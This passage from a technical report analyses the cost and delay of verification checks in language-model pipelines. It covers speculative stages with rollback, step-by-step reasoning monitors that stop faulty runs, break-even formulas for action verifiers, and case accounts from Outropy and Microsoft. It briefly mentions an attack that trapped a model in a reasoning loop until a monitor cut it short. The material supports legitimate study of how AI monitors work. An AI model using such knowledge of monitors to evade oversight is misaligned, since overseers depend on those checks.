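where m is the chance that the output stands. A user can set a limit on this amount. With m = 0.13, as for some verifiers of tool use, running the first stage ahead would lower the average only from 9 to 8.7 seconds and waste the stage 87% of the time. Speculation never delays the result in this example, because the discarded work fills time in which the system would have been idle. On a busy server, it could slow down other users' tasks.

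A verifier may also reword an output without changing its meaning, which makes a rollback unnecessary. Asking a model whether two versions agree takes 2 to 3 seconds, so Sherlock uses a measure of shared word sequences that takes less than 0.05 seconds. This measure distinguished equivalent from different answers fairly well for instructions and tool use, but it was little better than chance for programming and worse than chance for maths. Sherlock therefore always rolls back when the verifier revises a programming or maths output.

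The same caution applies to numbers in prose. Changing 124% to 12% in "Sales across all stores rose by 124% from 2023 to 2024" leaves ten of the eleven words the same, so a system that relied on shared words could keep the work built on the wrong figure.

The next table shows how much time the workflows saved by speculating instead of waiting for every check. The last column refers to the time that only the slowest 1% of runs exceed.

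| Benchmark | All stages finished | Verified result, mean | Verified result, slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| OMEGA (maths) | 53.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |

The second column of figures matters most, because the first includes answers that a check may still overturn. On OMEGA, the slowest runs gained almost nothing, so a service that promises a maximum response time could not rely on the average gain. The large critic, the judge and the second answering model had their own GPUs, so these checks did not compete with the stages running ahead. Ro and colleagues report the time saved but not how much computing the discarded stages used, so a designer cannot judge whether the time saved justifies the extra computing.

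### Actions that can't run ahead

Rollback works because the discarded results exist only inside the pipeline. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a file that a later stage has overwritten. If the first stage after the check in the example sent an email, running it before the check finished would send an email based on a wrong output one time in five, and the rerun would then send a second one. Such a stage has to wait for every check that could change its input.

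Only the irreversible part of a stage needs to wait for the check. For example, a stage can look up an address and draft an email during the check, then hold the draft until the check finishes. Showing an unverified answer to a person also counts as irreversible if the person might act on it.

This is easier when the software already separates the two kinds of work. ZenML's *Evolution from Monolithic to Task-Oriented LLM Pipelines in a Developer Assistant Product* (2025) describes how Outropy, which built an assistant for engineering managers, ran its pipelines on Temporal, a system that restarts interrupted workflows. Temporal keeps a workflow's logic, which it can safely repeat, apart from side effects such as model calls and database writes. Outropy used this separation to recover from failures, not to run steps before checks had finished, but a designer could also use it to decide which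 steps must wait. Repeating a model call only costs money, but a database write may need its own undo procedure.

### Checking while the model is still writing

A check can start before its stage has finished. The systems by Elimelech and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues do this with programs that judge the reasoning, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, used a second language model. Each time the first model completes a reasoning step, this monitor receives the question and all the steps so far. It checks for six kinds of fault, including misread questions, calculation errors and endless loops, and stops the first model when it finds one.

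On the school maths problems in GSM8K, runs with this monitor took 0.86 times as long as unmonitored runs. Runs with four other monitors took 1.03 to 2.01 times as long. Wang and colleagues think the time fell because the monitor ended faulty runs early. If so, the figure understates the time for a system that has to deliver an answer, because stopped runs would need another attempt.

The monitor also raised false alarms, flagging 2.07% of correct solutions on one benchmark and 5.75% on another. Those rates are low for a model-based verifier, but each false alarm stops a good run, which leads to a retry or a missing answer.

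The delay also depends on whether the monitor can keep up. Suppose the first model writes ten steps of 2 seconds each and every check takes 3 seconds. If the checks run in parallel, the last verdict arrives 3 seconds after the final step. If each check waits for the previous one, the last verdict arrives 12 seconds after the final step, because the delay grows by 1 second with each step after the first.

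Checks that run in parallel add little delay but still cost money. This monitor rereads the whole chain at every step, so its total input grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. With 20 steps of 200 tokens, the monitored model writes 4,000 tokens and the monitor reads 42,000, not counting its instructions and the question. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If they charge a fifth of the normal price, the monitor's input costs as much as 11,600 tokens at full price. Wang and colleagues count the tokens that the monitored model writes but not those that the monitor reads.

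The savings are much larger when a run goes badly wrong. In one test, an attack trapped a small model in a loop that lasted more than 428 seconds on average, and the monitor cut this to less than 4 seconds. This result supports using a lightweight check for runaway reasoning, though a simple length limit would also have ended these runs eventually.

### How much shorter a run must become

A check on an agent's actions can pay for itself if it prevents enough detours. Zou and colleagues wrote down the condition for a coding agent. An unchecked run costs x for the text the agent reads and y for the text it writes. Comparing actions changes this as follows:

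cost = (1 − z) × {x[1 + rc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + vy)} + G

Here c is the share of steps at which the system compares actions, n is the number of candidates, and z is the fraction by which the run becomes shorter. The price of rereading recent text is r times the normal price, and the verifier's writing costs v times as much as the agent's. G is the cost of deciding when to compare. (The paper calls r and v α and β, which stand for error rates here.)

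At a share c of the steps, the agent writes n candidates instead of one and rereads its history at a discounted price for each extra candidate. A verifier then reads the history and judges the candidates, which adds to the cost. A shorter run reduces everything inside the braces.

If G is negligible, the formula simplifies. Let E be the extra cost of comparing actions at every step, as a multiple of the cost of an unchecked run, before any shortening. The checked run then costs (1 − z)(1 + cE) times as much as the unchecked one, so it breaks even when

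z = cE / (1 + cE).

Zou and colleagues assume that reading costs four times as much as writing in total, that rereading costs a fifth of the normal price, and that v = 2. With three candidates, E is 1.92 if the verifier charges for its work and 0.72 if it is free. The run must then become shorter by the following amounts:

| Steps with a comparison | Paid verifier | Free verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
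| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 49% | 26% |
| 100% | 66% | 42% |

The largest reductions in the main tests were 17% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both with a comparison at every step. They fell far short of the 66% needed.

Even these requirements look too lenient. With the settings above and the observed run lengths, the formula predicts that, with MiniMax, comparing actions at every step would cost 2.4 times as much as not checking if the verifier is paid, and 1.5 times as much if it is free. The measured ratios were 3.35 and 2.26. If costs fall in proportion to run length, these ratios imply break-even points of about 75% and 62%. The formula may underestimate the ratios because an unchecked agent already rereads most of its history at a discount, so the extra writing adds proportionally more to the cost.

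MiniMax's runs averaged 46.4 steps with or without the trained verifier, but cost 9% more with it. The verifier compared alternatives at only 3.4% of steps, so runs needed to be only 2.4% shorter to break even. Both cost figures leave out the small model's reading. If that reading cost 5% as much as the agent's, runs would need to be about 6% shorter to break even, and most of the verifier's expense would come from deciding when to compare.

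Selective checking therefore has to justify its cost by solving more issues. With MiniMax, it raised spending by 9% and solved 1.73 more issues per 100, so each additional solved issue cost about as much as 5 unchecked runs. With DeepSeek, each cost about as much as 8 runs. Making three full attempts and letting a judge choose cost about 660 runs per additional solved issue with MiniMax and 190 with DeepSeek. The estimates for selective checking are uncertain because the gains were small, but the gap between the methods is too wide for that to reverse the ranking.

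All these ratios depend on the provider's prices. Larger discounts for rereading raised the relative cost of comparisons by the agent's own model, because the unchecked agent benefited even more from the discount. Higher prices for writing raised the relative cost of every method that produces several candidates.

### Whether early checks save later work

A check before an expensive stage saves money if it prevents enough repetitions of that stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Opt-Verifier* that their checks do this. Their system turns a description of a planning problem, such as which warehouses should serve which customers, into equations that a standard solver can handle.

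One check translates the equations back into a list of rules and compares them with the rules that the description implies. The other puts the solver's result into words and looks for absurdities. In one example, it flagged a plan in which a closed warehouse supplied 90 units to a customer. The errors these checks look for would not necessarily crash the program.

The table shows the average number of tokens per problem on an easy benchmark (NL4Opt) and a harder one (IndustryOR).

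| Work | NL4Opt | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the problem and writing the equations | 1,668 | 2,066 |
| Two checks | 777 | 1,010 |
| Revising the equations | 729 | 759 |
| Writing and debugging the program | 2,147 | 2,985 |

The checks account for about 15% of the tokens, much less than the coding. The system took 59 seconds per problem on IndustryOR, while two rival systems took 80 and 88. But Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rivals' managing models, which sometimes call the same agent repeatedly. They did not compare the cost of their system with and without the checks, so their results can't show that the checks saved anything overall.

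On IndustryOR, the checks and revisions use 1,769 tokens. They offset this only if coding and debugging would have used at least 59% more tokens without them. On NL4Opt, the figure is 70%. The second check can't save the first coding attempt, because it needs a solution from the solver and so can start only after a program has run. Even if the checks don't save tokens overall, they may still be worthwhile for accuracy, which fell on every benchmark where Liu and colleagues tested removing either check.

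Zou and colleagues offer more direct evidence that better checking can reduce later work. On 202 difficult issues, they kept the same trained gate and changed only the model that chose among the candidate actions. At one threshold, the agent's own work cost 1.30 times the baseline when the free small model chose and 1.08 times when the much larger MiniMax did. MiniMax's fees offset almost all of that saving, so the totals were 1.30 and 1.29. But with an untrained gate at the same threshold, MiniMax was more expensive, at 1.45 against 1.11. Better choices may save work, but these were separate runs with few repetitions, so the saving is not dependable.

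### Reports from working systems

Benchmarks measure tokens and seconds, but companies also pay people to review rejected outputs, find the causes of errors and maintain the checks. In *Building AI Products Part II*, Calcado (2025) gives a first-hand account of these costs at Outropy.

The company's assistant wrote each user a daily briefing. Its pipeline summarised Slack discussions, merged duplicates, chose the three topics that mattered most to the user and wrote the text. In one case, an engineer mentioned that they might be out with the flu the next day. A later stage connected this with COVID-19 rules, and the briefing advised the manager of the engineer's fully remote team to enforce social distancing.

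Outropy added a gate at the end of its pipeline, which worked well for a while. When the gate rejected a briefing, the only options were to rerun the pipeline or ask a person to intervene. As the company connected more sources, such as GitHub and Jira, errors accumulated until the gate rejected most briefings and people had to review them. The team then added validation and automatic correction at several points, which made the pipeline more complex.

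A late gate is expensive when it rejects most briefings. If each of four stages and the check costs 1 unit, an attempt costs 5 units. If the gate accepts 40% of briefings and every rerun has the same chance, an accepted briefing costs 12.5 units on average, compared with 4 units without a gate. The real cost could be higher because reruns on the same messages would probably repeat some of the errors, and a person's time costs far more than a model call.

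The account gives only limited support for earlier gates. Calcado gives no rejection rate and doesn't say how many rejected briefings were wrong, so many of the rejections may have been false alarms. He also gives no figures for cost or errors after the change. The company added sources, stages and checks over the same period. It later built a commercial platform on this design, which gives Calcado a reason to present it favourably. The account shows that a late gate can overload its reviewers, but not how often this happens or how much earlier checks help.

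The benchmark studies do not include maintenance. Each gate adds code that can break when a model or a data format changes. Outropy's engineers had to search through model calls, intermediate outputs and stored results to find the source of a bad briefing. They had also copied code between pipelines to save time, and even switching from one model provider's interface to another took several weeks.

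Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, which is to remove the need for some checks. The engineers built a prototype that turns shift logs from industrial sites into structured summaries. A single model call always produced a valid file, but a check with a simple program showed that none of the files had content in every required section.

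The engineers then checked which fields in the summary had values that already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and operators' descriptions. Ordinary code now copies these fields, and the model makes only the remaining judgements, such as how to classify an event. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the program keeps the original and records the discrepancy. A copied field can still repeat a mistake in the log, but it no longer needs a gate to catch model errors.

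The first version of this design raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the failures came from logs in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The team made the program write an explicit note when there was nothing to report, and the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. The new design uses two smaller model calls instead of one large one, and it took days to build, about as long as the first prototype. Microsoft gives no figures for tokens or response times.

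The evidence is weak even for the completeness rate. The team tested the system on 15 synthetic logs and used failures on those logs to decide what to fix, so the final 100% is a poor guide to performance on new logs. The rate also measures only whether each section has content, so a summary that puts an event in the wrong category would still pass.
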